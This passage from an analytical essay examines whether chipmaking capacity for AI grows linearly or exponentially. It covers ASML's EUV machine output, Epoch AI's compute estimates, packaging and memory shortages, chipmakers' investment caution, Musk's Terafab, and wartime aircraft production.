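People in the industry disagree about how much the shortage of machines matters. "ASML itself is now the bottleneck," according to Han Dieperink, chief investment officer at Aureus, a wealth manager that owns ASML shares. TSMC said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, but that was three months before ASML acknowledged the shortfall. A large, established customer like TSMC may also get its machines while others wait. Chipmakers' caution has kept orders below what AI companies would like, and a giant new fab such as Elon Musk's proposed Terafab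 could add a lot of demand.

ASML's response to the boom is thus better evidence for a delay than for a fixed limit. Within about a year it found room to build many more machines, and it started a new campus before the old buildings were full. It hasn't yet shown that it and its suppliers can build new factories fast enough to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

### Faster machines

The wafer capacity added by new lithography machines can grow faster than the number of machines made. Dassen estimates that the low-NA machines made in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those made in 2026, with 30% more machines. The average new machine will be about 12% faster because ASML will have stopped making an older, slower model.

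A still faster model should arrive in 2027 and reach full production in 2028. It will process 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current model after its latest upgrade. If ASML made 85 machines at the current speed in 2027 and 110 at the new speed in 2028, the number of machines made each year would rise by 29%, but the wafer capacity added each year would rise by about 46%. ASML expects to reach at least 330 wafers an hour around 2030. Going from 230 to 330 in four or five years is an improvement of 7–9% a year.

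If machines kept getting faster at that pace, fab capacity would eventually grow exponentially, by about 8% a year, even if ASML never made more than 110 machines a year.

Upgrades to installed machines are tied even more closely to exponential growth. An upgrade that makes every machine 4% faster adds 4% to capacity whether fabs have 300 machines or 3,000, so growth from upgrades compounds, but only as long as ASML keeps finding improvements of that size. The latest upgrade adds 10 wafers an hour to ASML's current model, so upgrading 100 machines would add as much capacity as buying four new ones, without any extra cleanroom space. According to ASML, many upgrades are mainly software and take effect at once.

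Chip output won't rise quite as fast as these speeds suggest. Chipmakers are using EUV for more layers in both processors and memory. If a wafer needs 25 passes through an EUV machine instead of 20, a machine that is 25% faster finishes no more wafers than before. The chips on those wafers may be better, so computing power can still rise. Tom's Hardware points out that the other machines in the fab also have to keep up.

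### Ways to make chips with fewer EUV machines

If EUV machines remain scarce, chipmakers can print some fine patterns with immersion machines by multiple patterning, which splits one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Each pass takes machine time and adds steps between exposures. ASML reports, however, that memory makers are increasingly replacing multiple patterning with a single EUV exposure because it is more cost-effective.

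Multiple patterning also requires more machines. Suppose a layer takes four immersion passes instead of one EUV pass. Replacing an EUV machine that processes 230 wafers an hour would then take almost three immersion machines, even if each ran at 330 wafers an hour, the speed of a model that ASML plans to introduce. ASML's entire annual output of about 130 immersion machines could replace fewer than 50 EUV machines, leaving none for the many layers that already need immersion. Multiple patterning could relieve a shortage of EUV machines, but chipmakers would soon be short of immersion machines instead.

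Chipmakers have shown that one exposure on a High-NA machine can replace three or four on a low-NA machine for some complex layers, and for some critical layers the number of process steps can fall by a factor of ten. Fewer exposures would also reduce the need for other fab machines, such as those that deposit and etch material between exposures.

Intel already uses High-NA machines for some layers of its 18A process. It can print these layers with either type of EUV machine and gets the same share of working chips from both, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory production in 2028. TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030 or 2031, and an analyst on ASML's July call noted that TSMC had called the machines too expensive.

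High-NA machines can't add much capacity yet because ASML makes so few of them. It may ship five in 2026. If each did the work of three or four low-NA machines, the five would do the work of 15 to 20, but only on layers that currently need several exposures. ASML says it isn't sacrificing High-NA production to make more low-NA machines, but if it greatly increased production of both, they would compete for the same cleanrooms.

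China has the strongest reason to look for an alternative to ASML. Export restrictions prevent its chipmakers from buying EUV machines and advanced DUV machines, so they rely on older equipment. In April 2026, US lawmakers proposed a law that could also stop ASML from selling the DUV machines it can still sell there. Fouquet told Toby Sterling of Reuters that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an interest in making this argument, since China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, but restrictions do give China more reason to build its own machines.

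A ban could free some immersion machines for chipmakers elsewhere in the short run. A Chinese EUV machine would matter more in the long run, because world output would no longer depend on one company's buildings and suppliers. But a new producer could be limited, as ASML is, by having only a few suppliers of mirrors and light sources. A second source of machines would speed up growth but wouldn't by itself make it exponential.

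Other toolmakers can also delay new fabs. Fouquet expects occasional bottlenecks throughout the chip supply chain, and the long waits for chipmaking tools in late 2022 show that a surge in demand can overwhelm toolmakers other than ASML. For most other fab machines, chipmakers can turn to another supplier if one can't or won't expand, but only ASML makes EUV machines, so customers have to wait for it.

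## What the record of wafers, chips and computing power shows

AI computing power has roughly tripled every year since 2022, even though machines, fabs and trained engineers all take years to add. Factory capacity has grown much more slowly. SEMI (2025) expected the world's capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in common use, to grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, and leading-edge capacity by about 14% a year. Computing power can grow faster than wafer capacity because chip designers use a growing share of wafers for AI and get more computing power out of each one.

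### What the 3.3-fold figure measures

Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. It describes this as growth in the total computing power available, but it fitted the trend to the chips that companies sold each quarter, so the figure measures growth in output rather than in installed computing power.

If output rises by a steady percentage for long enough, the installed total ends up growing at the same rate, so the two are easy to confuse. Output is the better guide to chip-making, partly because the growth of a running total depends on when the count starts. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports a 1,000-fold increase in AI computing power since the start of 2022, whereas growth of 3.3-fold a year would give about 200-fold. One possible reason for the gap is that Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in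 2022, so a running total omits earlier chips and starts close to zero.

Nvidia has the longest quarterly record. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for its individual chips.

| Third quarter of | Nvidia chips sold | Computing power in H100-equivalents | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 2.4-fold |
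| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.9-fold |

The computing power added each year rose from 269,000 to 490,000 and then to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so growth was clearly not linear. But in the last of these years Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than the year before, partly because it almost stopped selling the H20, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market. Excluding the H20, the number of chips sold rose by 28% while their computing power tripled.

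The 3.3-fold average also includes an exceptional year, 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold following the release of ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI. Growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates, from a longer record, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth of about 2.5-fold a year is therefore a more sensible starting point for projections than 3.3-fold.

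### Where the growth comes from

The computing power of the AI chips made in a year is the product of three things:

AI computing power = leading-edge wafers × share used for AI × computing power per wafer

Their growth factors multiply in the same way. If computing power grows 3.3-fold and the number of wafers rises by 14%, the product of the other two parts must grow by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 1.14, or about 2.9.

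There is enough data for 2025 to estimate each part. According to Epoch AI, 2.7 times as much computing power was added that year as in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by an assumed price per wafer, then scaling up the result on the assumption that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity. The quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 7.1% of these wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025.

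| Part | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor | Part of the total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.53 | 43% |
| Share used by the four designers | 7.1% | 10% | 1.41 | 35% |
| Computing power per wafer | – | – | 1.25 | 22% |
| AI computing power added | – | – | 2.7 | 100% |

(The last column uses logarithms, because the factors multiply rather than add.)

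The factor of 1.25 is what remains after the other two, so it includes the effect of their errors, but it looks plausible. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s but has two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so it gets only about 26% more computing power from the same amount of silicon. The true improvement may be somewhat higher, because Nvidia also used wafers for chips it didn't sell. US export rules left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in April 2025, and it reportedly had another 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year.

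Epoch AI's estimates imply that the number of wafers grew by 53% in 2025, while SEMI expected leading-edge capacity to grow by only 15%. SEMI uses a broader measure, which includes 7-nanometre processes and counts what fabs could make. By that measure, capacity was 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, or about 11.8 million a year, which is three times Epoch AI's count. Chipmakers can therefore increase the supply of the newest wafers by converting older lines and running their fabs closer to full capacity, without expanding overall capacity nearly as much.

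Some of the 53% may also reflect higher prices, because Epoch AI assumes that the price of a wafer stays the same. It checked its figures against SemiAnalysis's count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers for 2025. Epoch AI had about 1.28 million and SemiAnalysis about 1.19 million, so the error is probably too small to explain much of the gap.

If SEMI's 15% is roughly right, new capacity and better use of silicon together account for a factor of about 1.44 (1.15 × 1.25). The remaining factor of 1.9 came from either moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI or getting more of the newest wafers out of the same fabs. By this rough estimate, nearly two thirds of the growth in 2025 came from changes that can't continue indefinitely.

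Chip improvements have no such fixed limit, but they come in jumps, and their size depends on how they are measured. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, which also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips.

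By that measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips equals eight H200s, but the next generation, the VR200, improves on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the findings. An unusually good generation of chips can therefore hide slow growth in the number of wafers for a year or two, and a weaker one can make growth seem to stall. The index also measures theoretical performance, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed.

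### How much further AI's share can rise

If the four designers' share of leading-edge wafers kept growing by a factor of 1.41 a year from 10% in 2025, it would reach 100% in under seven years. If the total number of these wafers grew more slowly than in 2025, the share would have to rise faster to keep computing power growing at the same rate, and would reach 100% sooner.

If wafers increase by 14% a year and computing power per wafer by 30%, the share of wafers used for AI has to grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ (1.14 × 1.3), or about 1.7, each year to keep output growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which is a slightly different measure from computing power per wafer but is close to the estimate for 2025.

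| Year | AI's share of wafers | Growth in AI computing power made |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | – |
| 2026 | 17% | 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 28% | 2.5-fold |
| 2028 | 48% | 2.5-fold |
| 2029 | 81% | 2.5-fold |
| 2030 | 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 2031 | 100% | 1.5-fold |

For four years, the growth of computing power shows no sign that the wafer supply is growing by only 14% a year. Computing power growth then drops to about 48% a year within two years. In practice, the slowdown would start earlier and be more gradual, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need some of these wafers.

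Even then, the growth of computing power would be a poor test of whether fabs are expanding linearly or exponentially. If the number of wafers rose every year by the same amount as in 2026, wafer growth would fall from 14% to about 8% by 2031. Computing power would still grow by 41% that year, compared with 48% if wafers kept growing by 14%, and a single good or bad chip generation makes a bigger difference than that.

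An estimate in an online forum discussion puts the ceiling sooner. By that estimate, AI accounted for about 20% of TSMC's volume and, if trends continued, would need more than all of TSMC's output by 2027. The reasoning is sound, but the date is probably too early. The four designers used about 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, while TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers of all kinds, so 20% is far too high as a share of wafers. It may be closer to AI's share of TSMC's revenue, since AI chips use expensive wafers and packaging. Going from 20% to 100% by 2027 would also require AI's needs to grow much faster than TSMC's output. In 2025, the four designers' use of leading-edge wafers grew 2.2-fold, while the supply of those wafers grew by half.

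The 10% figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI first published an estimate of about 12% in March 2026, then lowered it to 11%, and now gives about 10% in its methodology. Among other changes, it shortened the assumed time between making a wafer and selling the finished chip from 16 weeks to 10. The estimate also leaves out smaller chip designers, so AI's full share must be somewhat higher.

The ceiling could be much closer for the newest process. Epoch AI expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips move to 3 nanometres. If all the wafers the four designers used in 2025 had been 3-nanometre wafers, they would have taken 27% of the supply instead of 10%.

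Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI's share end in late 2025, but chip sales suggest that the share has risen since. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the chips' combined computing power doubled. No fab could have added capacity that fast, so the extra wafers must have come from other products, from inventory or from lines that Broadcom had reserved in advance.

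AI chip designers can easily afford to outbid other customers for wafers. Processor wafers made up $7 billion of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025. Paying twice as much for every wafer would have raised their component costs by about 13%.

### Packaging and memory

Designers had much less room to do this with packaging and memory. The shares of about 90% in *Measured from the feed* come from Epoch AI's March 2026 analysis. Epoch AI has since revised the packaging share to about 87%.

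At the height of the shortage, the four designers used an estimated 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could use it, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

The estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity now include a forecast for the end of 2026, which makes its growth much easier to classify.

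| End of year | Estimated wafers a month | Added during the year (midpoints) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 23,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 32,500 | 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 30,000 | 43% |

If the ranges are right, the forecast for 2026 rules out the nearly exponential growth that the earlier figures allowed. Capacity grew at least 2.2-fold in 2024, from 16,000 wafers a month or less to 35,000 or more, and two more years at that rate would bring it to at least 167,000, which is above the forecast. A straight line fits all four ranges, for example with 14,000, 39,500, 65,000 and 90,500 wafers a month.

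Packaging is the best example of linear growth in the AI supply chain, but it is weak evidence that TSMC couldn't have kept growing its packaging capacity exponentially. Growth slowed after the shortage eased, when TSMC had less reason to keep doubling capacity. Packaging also started as a small part of a much larger company, so one would expect it to grow fast at first (about sevenfold in three years) and then more slowly.

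High-bandwidth memory became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. The four designers used about 66% of the world's supply in 2024, 90% in 2025 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that Blackwell chips need much more memory: a B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100. Another is that the United States restricted sales of this memory to China from the end of 2024, so American designers could take over China's share of the supply, though only once. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as they stocked up before the deadline.

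Estimates of the high-bandwidth memory market are in dollars, which makes it hard to tell how quickly memory makers are increasing supply. The market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Revenue is price times volume, and newer generations of this memory sell at different prices from older ones. If prices rise by 30% and output by 20%, revenue rises by 56%, almost three times the growth in output.

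This is a particular danger with figures for 2026. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, so buyers compete for a limited supply and revenue can rise without any new factories. Rental prices for AI chips have already risen in the same way, by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although the chips were no faster than before.

Wafer counts avoid this problem, and for memory they show very little growth. SEMI expects the world's memory fabs to have capacity for 4.1 million 300-millimetre wafers a month in 2026 and 4.2 million in 2027, according to EMSNow. That is an increase of about 2%, even though memory makers will spend 29% more on equipment in 2026 and another 11% in 2027.

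The two figures are consistent. New equipment can take years to add capacity, and much of it replaces older equipment so that the same number of wafers can store more data. Memory makers can also use existing wafers for high-bandwidth memory instead of the ordinary kind. In a single quarter of 2024, high-bandwidth memory rose from 30% to 40% of SK Hynix's revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in computers. As with processors, the supply of memory for AI can grow for some years while the total hardly changes, but this leaves less memory for PCs, phones and servers.

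### The growth of wafer capacity itself

The 14% a year that SEMI gives for leading-edge capacity is a compound annual growth rate. It depends only on the first and last years, so it can't show whether growth is linear or exponential. The table compares SEMI's figures for the years in between, in thousands of wafers a month, with a straight line and an exponential curve that have the same start and end.

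| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI's forecast | 850 | 982 | 1,160 | – | 1,437 |
| Straight line | 850 | 997 | 1,143 | 1,290 | 1,437 |
| 14% a year | 850 | 969 | 1,105 | 1,260 | 1,437 |

The forecast for 2026 is above both, but much closer to the straight line. Capacity is forecast to grow by 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, then by an average of only about 11% a year. But the forecast dates from June 2025, before ASML decided to raise its output of EUV machines so much, and it probably reflects the fabs that companies had announced by then more than the number they could build.

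SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that capacity for 300-millimetre wafers of all kinds will grow by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. A constant or slightly rising growth rate fits exponential growth. But rounding alone could account for the difference between 7% and 8%, and the last three years are forecasts.

So far, the AI boom has hardly affected this total. In March 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, SEMI (2023) forecast a capacity of 9.6 million wafers a month in 2026. Its 2025 forecast implies about 9.7 million. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips that companies sell each quarter has grown more than twentyfold. This contrast is the strongest evidence that AI has grown mainly within an industry that was expanding anyway. The record can't yet show how quickly the industry expands when AI companies want far more chips, because most of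 the fabs ordered during the boom haven't opened.

Chipmakers started mass production on 300-millimetre wafers in about 2001. If capacity had grown linearly from then to 9.7 million wafers a month in 2026, it would have risen by about 390,000 wafers a month each year. SEMI's growth rate of 7% implies an addition of about 630,000 in 2026, so the additions have grown over time and a straight line fits badly.

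The history of 300-millimetre capacity fits the layered model, in which toolmakers raise their output by a fixed amount each year, about as well as it fits steady exponential growth of 7%. It therefore doesn't show that the growth is exponential. Under the layered model, capacity grows as the square of time, so after 25 years its annual growth rate would be 2/25, or 8%, which is close to the actual rate. Linear growth would give 4%.

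The comparison is rough, because in the early years chipmakers built many 300-millimetre fabs to replace ones that used smaller wafers. Those older fabs are still a large part of the industry. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts their capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month, growing 3% in 2026. A 200-millimetre wafer has less than half the area of a 300-millimetre one, so this capacity is equivalent to about 3.5 million of the larger wafers a month. Including the older fabs lowers the industry's growth rate to about 6%.

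At such low rates, it takes a long time to tell linear growth from exponential growth. Ten years of compounding at 7% gives 1.97 times the original capacity, while linear growth with the same first step gives 1.70 times. The fabs that companies have ordered since the boom began may raise the growth rate well above 7%. If they do, whether the rate then stays there or falls back could show sooner which kind of growth it is.

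## Whether money and caution, more than factories, hold expansion back

Chipmakers' willingness to take risks will partly determine how many fabs open in the coming years. On one view, the industry could expand much faster but grows slowly because its owners reinvest less than they could.

When Elon Musk presented plans for an enormous fab of his own in March 2026, he complained that there is "a maximum rate at which Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others are comfortable expanding". Van Gerven reports that Musk said this rate is much lower than he would like.

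### Why chipmakers hesitate

A fab has to earn back its cost over many years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* estimates that a 2-nanometre production unit that can make 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion. The table spreads $30 billion over the wafers the unit makes, ignoring interest and running costs.

| Years at full production | Wafers made | Fab cost per wafer |
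|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720,000 | $42,000 |
| 5 | 1.2 million | $25,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 million | $12,500 |

An owner who expects ten good years and gets three will have charged far too little for each wafer.

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project write that gas turbine makers, which also supply data centres, expanded in the early 2000s because they expected electricity demand to soar. Demand collapsed, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted them. AI spending could also fall suddenly. The market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, either because borrowing became expensive or because AI companies developed new models more slowly.

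Customers could take over some of this risk by paying in advance or signing long contracts, and it would cost them little relative to what they already spend. If TSMC insisted on earning back the $30 billion in three years instead of ten, each wafer would cost about $29,000 more. The 55,000 most advanced wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips would then cost about $1.6 billion more, or about 3% of the $50 billion price of the data centre that uses them. The same faster payback for memory would add to this.

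*Thoughts on the AI buildout* calls this gap between what fabs cost and what customers pay for AI hardware a "fab CapEx overhang" (CapEx, or capital expenditure, is spending on buildings and equipment). By its estimates, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 could have paid for everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years, and Nvidia's revenue that year almost matched what the five largest toolmakers had spent on research and capital over 25 years.

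But a guarantee protects a chipmaker only if the company that gives it can pay. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly through Amazon and Microsoft, and were on track for only $20 billion in revenue. A chipmaker would need a ten-year contract most if AI demand collapsed, but such companies might then be unable to honour it. Money paid in advance is safer, which may be why ASML now asks for large down payments.

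### What chipmakers are spending

TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom. It invested about $150 billion over five years, an average of $30 billion a year, and spent no more than that average in 2024. Its spending rose in 2025, but only to about a tenth of the $400 billion that American companies were spending on AI infrastructure.

TSMC's investment has since kept pace with its sales. It invested about a third of its revenue in 2024 ($29.8 billion of $90 billion) and in 2025 ($40.9 billion of $122 billion). In October 2026 it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% and kept its investment budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That budget is slightly more than a third of the forecast revenue.

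In the Feldman–Mahalanobis model, exponential growth requires a constant share. Capacity will still grow more slowly than spending, because newer fabs cost more.

TSMC could afford to invest more. In the third quarter of 2026 it made a profit of $23.6 billion and invested $13.8 billion. But it may not be able to spend much faster. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts TSMC's investment in the first nine months at $40.6 billion. To reach even the low end of its budget for the year, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third.

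Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five. Analysts' average forecast for its 2027 investment is about $75 billion, an increase of about 21%, while UBS forecasts $90 billion, an increase of about 45%. Wei said in October that TSMC was expanding as fast as it could and still couldn't make enough advanced packaging, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). He would be unlikely to tell customers if TSMC were holding back, but the number of fabs under construction supports his claim. Caution explains TSMC's spending in 2024 better than its spending in 2026.

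TSMC is less committed to expanding after 2028. It has applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion site in Texas that wouldn't produce chips until 2031, but Tom's Hardware notes that the application doesn't oblige it to build there.

Memory makers look more cautious. Samsung expected its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 to be almost nine times what it was a year earlier, yet SEMI expects memory makers to spend only 29% more on equipment this year. SK Hynix and Micron have said the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030. Memory makers profit greatly from high prices during a shortage, so they have less reason to hurry than their customers do.

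Not every customer asks for very fast growth either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade. That is 7% a year, half the rate SEMI forecasts for the industry.

### Terafab

Musk's answer to the chipmakers' caution is Terafab, a joint project of his companies Tesla and SpaceX that Intel has since joined. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Musk wants to start with about 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million. He also wants to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of chips a year, mostly for data centres in space.

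Construction began in October 2026 on the $16.8 billion first phase of Elon Musk's chip factory in Grimes County, Texas. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that planning documents put the initial cost at $55 billion, which could rise to $119 billion with later expansions.

Zakon.kz's *Крупнейшее здание на Земле уже строят* (2026) quotes Tesla's latest schedule, given on 3 December. A smaller fab at Tesla's factory near Austin should start its first machines in the first half of 2027 and make a test chip around June. Tesla still plans volume production for late 2028 and a million wafers a month after 2032. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that Musk has called the timetable "very aggressive".

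Terafab has told toolmakers that 700,000 of the million wafers would be for memory and 300,000 for processors, according to a Russian article, *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). The memory wafers alone would match or exceed Samsung's current DRAM capacity.

These plans don't fit together well:

- **Money.** At Tom's Hardware's estimate of what 2-nanometre capacity costs, $119 billion would pay for only 68,000 to 95,000 processor wafers a month. Capacity for 300,000 would cost $375–525 billion, before any memory.
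- **Output.** By Dylan Patel's figures for Rubin chips, 300,000 processor wafers a month are enough for about 65 gigawatts of chips a year, far less than a terawatt.
- **Machines.** Those processor wafers would need about 120 EUV machines, more than the 110 standard ones that ASML may make in 2028. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Business Insider that a new customer would probably wait a couple of years for its first.

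Terafab also needs people who know how to run a fab. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) reports that TSMC has confirmed it is discussing the project, but only on condition that it operates the fab. Musk insists that his own companies will build and run it, though he hasn't ruled out leasing part of it to TSMC.

Terafab will be a useful test of how much caution limits expansion. If caution is the main obstacle, an owner as willing to spend as Musk should be able to add a lot of capacity by the early 2030s. If machines and skills are scarcer than money, Terafab will either fall far behind schedule or add little to the world's capacity because it buys machines that other chipmakers would have bought.

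### What it costs to hurry

Economists call the extra expense of building quickly an adjustment cost. Suppliers charge more for urgent orders, inexperienced workers make mistakes, and new machines stand idle until other parts arrive. Epoch AI's model *GATE* assumes that this cost rises much more steeply for computing hardware than for ordinary capital goods.

Let x be the amount added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Let a be the adjustment timescale in years and n the exponent that sets how steeply costs rise. The formulas in *GATE* then give

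average cost of a new unit ÷ normal price = ((1 + ax)ⁿ − 1) ÷ (nax)

For ordinary capital, n is 2 and a defaults to one year. For computing hardware, n defaults to 4 and a to two years. The table shows the results for an existing stock worth 100 at normal prices. The extra cost is what the buyer pays above the normal price for everything added that year.

| Added in a year | Ordinary capital: price of a unit | Ordinary capital: extra cost | Computing hardware: price of a unit | Computing hardware: extra cost |
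|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 times normal | 3 | 2 times normal | 26 |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 12.5 | 3.75 times | 138 |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 50 | 10 times | 900 |
| 200% | 2 times | 200 | 39 times | 7,600 |

Each time the pace of expansion doubles, the extra cost of ordinary capital quadruples. For computing hardware, the extra cost rises about fivefold when the pace goes from 25% to 50%, and more than eightfold when it goes from 100% to 200%. The increase approaches sixteenfold, as it would be under a fourth power, only when expansion is extremely fast.

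Spending more therefore speeds up expansion relatively little. Spending the value of the whole existing stock in one year increases ordinary capital by 73% but computing hardware by only 37%. Doubling the spending on hardware raises its increase to about 52%.

Epoch AI chose the values for hardware by judgement. It picked an exponent of 4 because it considers the chip supply chain much harder to expand than ordinary industry. The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's construction times for fabs, with a range of one to four years. But we can't tell from a fab's construction time how much more it would cost to build twice as many at once. The one-year timescale for ordinary capital is better supported, since economists have estimated such costs from British data for 1970 to 2000.

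The default values also fit the recent past badly. AI computing power has roughly tripled every year since 2022, an addition of about 200% a year. According to the table, chips should therefore have cost 39 times the normal price. Nvidia's chips are expensive, but not nearly that expensive. The most likely reason is that much of the growth came from better chips and from wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs, both of which are far cheaper than building fabs. The formula may become more realistic once most of the wafers that can be diverted to AI chips have been.

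Adjustment costs of this kind slow growth without making it linear. In *GATE*, the cost depends on how fast the industry expands relative to its existing stock, so an industry ten times as large can add ten times as much at the same price per unit. This is an assumption, and the linear and exponential cases differ on it. If the cost instead depended on the number of machines added, perhaps because the world had a fixed number of mirror specialists, a steady price would lead to linear growth.

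### Rock's law

Even an owner willing to invest needs more money for each new fab than for the last. According to Rock's law, the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years.

A participant in an online forum argued that the rising cost of fabs must eventually stop the growth of computing power. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when the world's yearly output was about $85 trillion. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, a single fab will cost as much as the world's yearly output by about 2080.

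The arithmetic is right, but a more expensive fab can also produce much more computing power. Epoch AI finds that AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, which compounds to 2.9 times in four years. If fabs stay the same share of a chip's cost, a fab that costs twice as much as one from four years earlier produces 5.7 times as much computing power. Spending on fabs could then stay flat, and each year's new fabs would still produce 30% more computing power than the previous year's.

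The forum participant, who works in a related field, replied that fabs don't scale down well. A fiftieth of the price of a giant fab won't buy one that makes a fiftieth as many chips. An EUV machine with a much weaker laser, for example, would make no EUV light. This would be a serious problem if one fab used up the industry's whole budget, but TSMC alone is building about 20.

A better objection is that chips improve partly because companies keep spending more on developing them. If that spending could grow only as fast as the world economy, chips would probably improve more slowly too. That limit is still distant. TSMC's 2026 budget is less than 0.06% of the world's yearly output of about $110 trillion. If its investment grew by 20% a year and the world economy by 3%, it would take almost 20 years to reach 1%. After that, growth in fab spending might have to slow towards that of the economy,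 which would still be exponential.

### American aircraft in the Second World War

The United States showed in the 1940s how fast a complex industry can expand when the government takes over the financial risk. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 aircraft a year. The rounded figures below are for military aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft made | Increase over the year before | Growth |
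|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 13,000 | 3.2-fold |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 29,000 | 2.5-fold |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 38,000 | 1.8-fold |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 10,000 | 1.1-fold |

Aircraft output rose 16-fold in four years, although the growth rate fell every year. The figure for 1944 understates that year's growth, because factories were making more heavy bombers, which took much more work to build than fighters or trainers.

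The government paid for most of the new aircraft factories, and it often promised to cover manufacturers' costs and pay them a fixed fee. The manufacturers therefore had little to lose if the war ended early. In 1946, after the war, output fell below 2,000 military aircraft. A company that had built the factories with its own money, expecting ten years of orders, would have been ruined, which is what chipmakers fear.

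Aircraft makers also got help from carmakers, which stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to engines, aircraft parts and whole bombers. Even so, money and urgency didn't remove the delays. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't approach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. A fab takes about as long to build and bring to full output.

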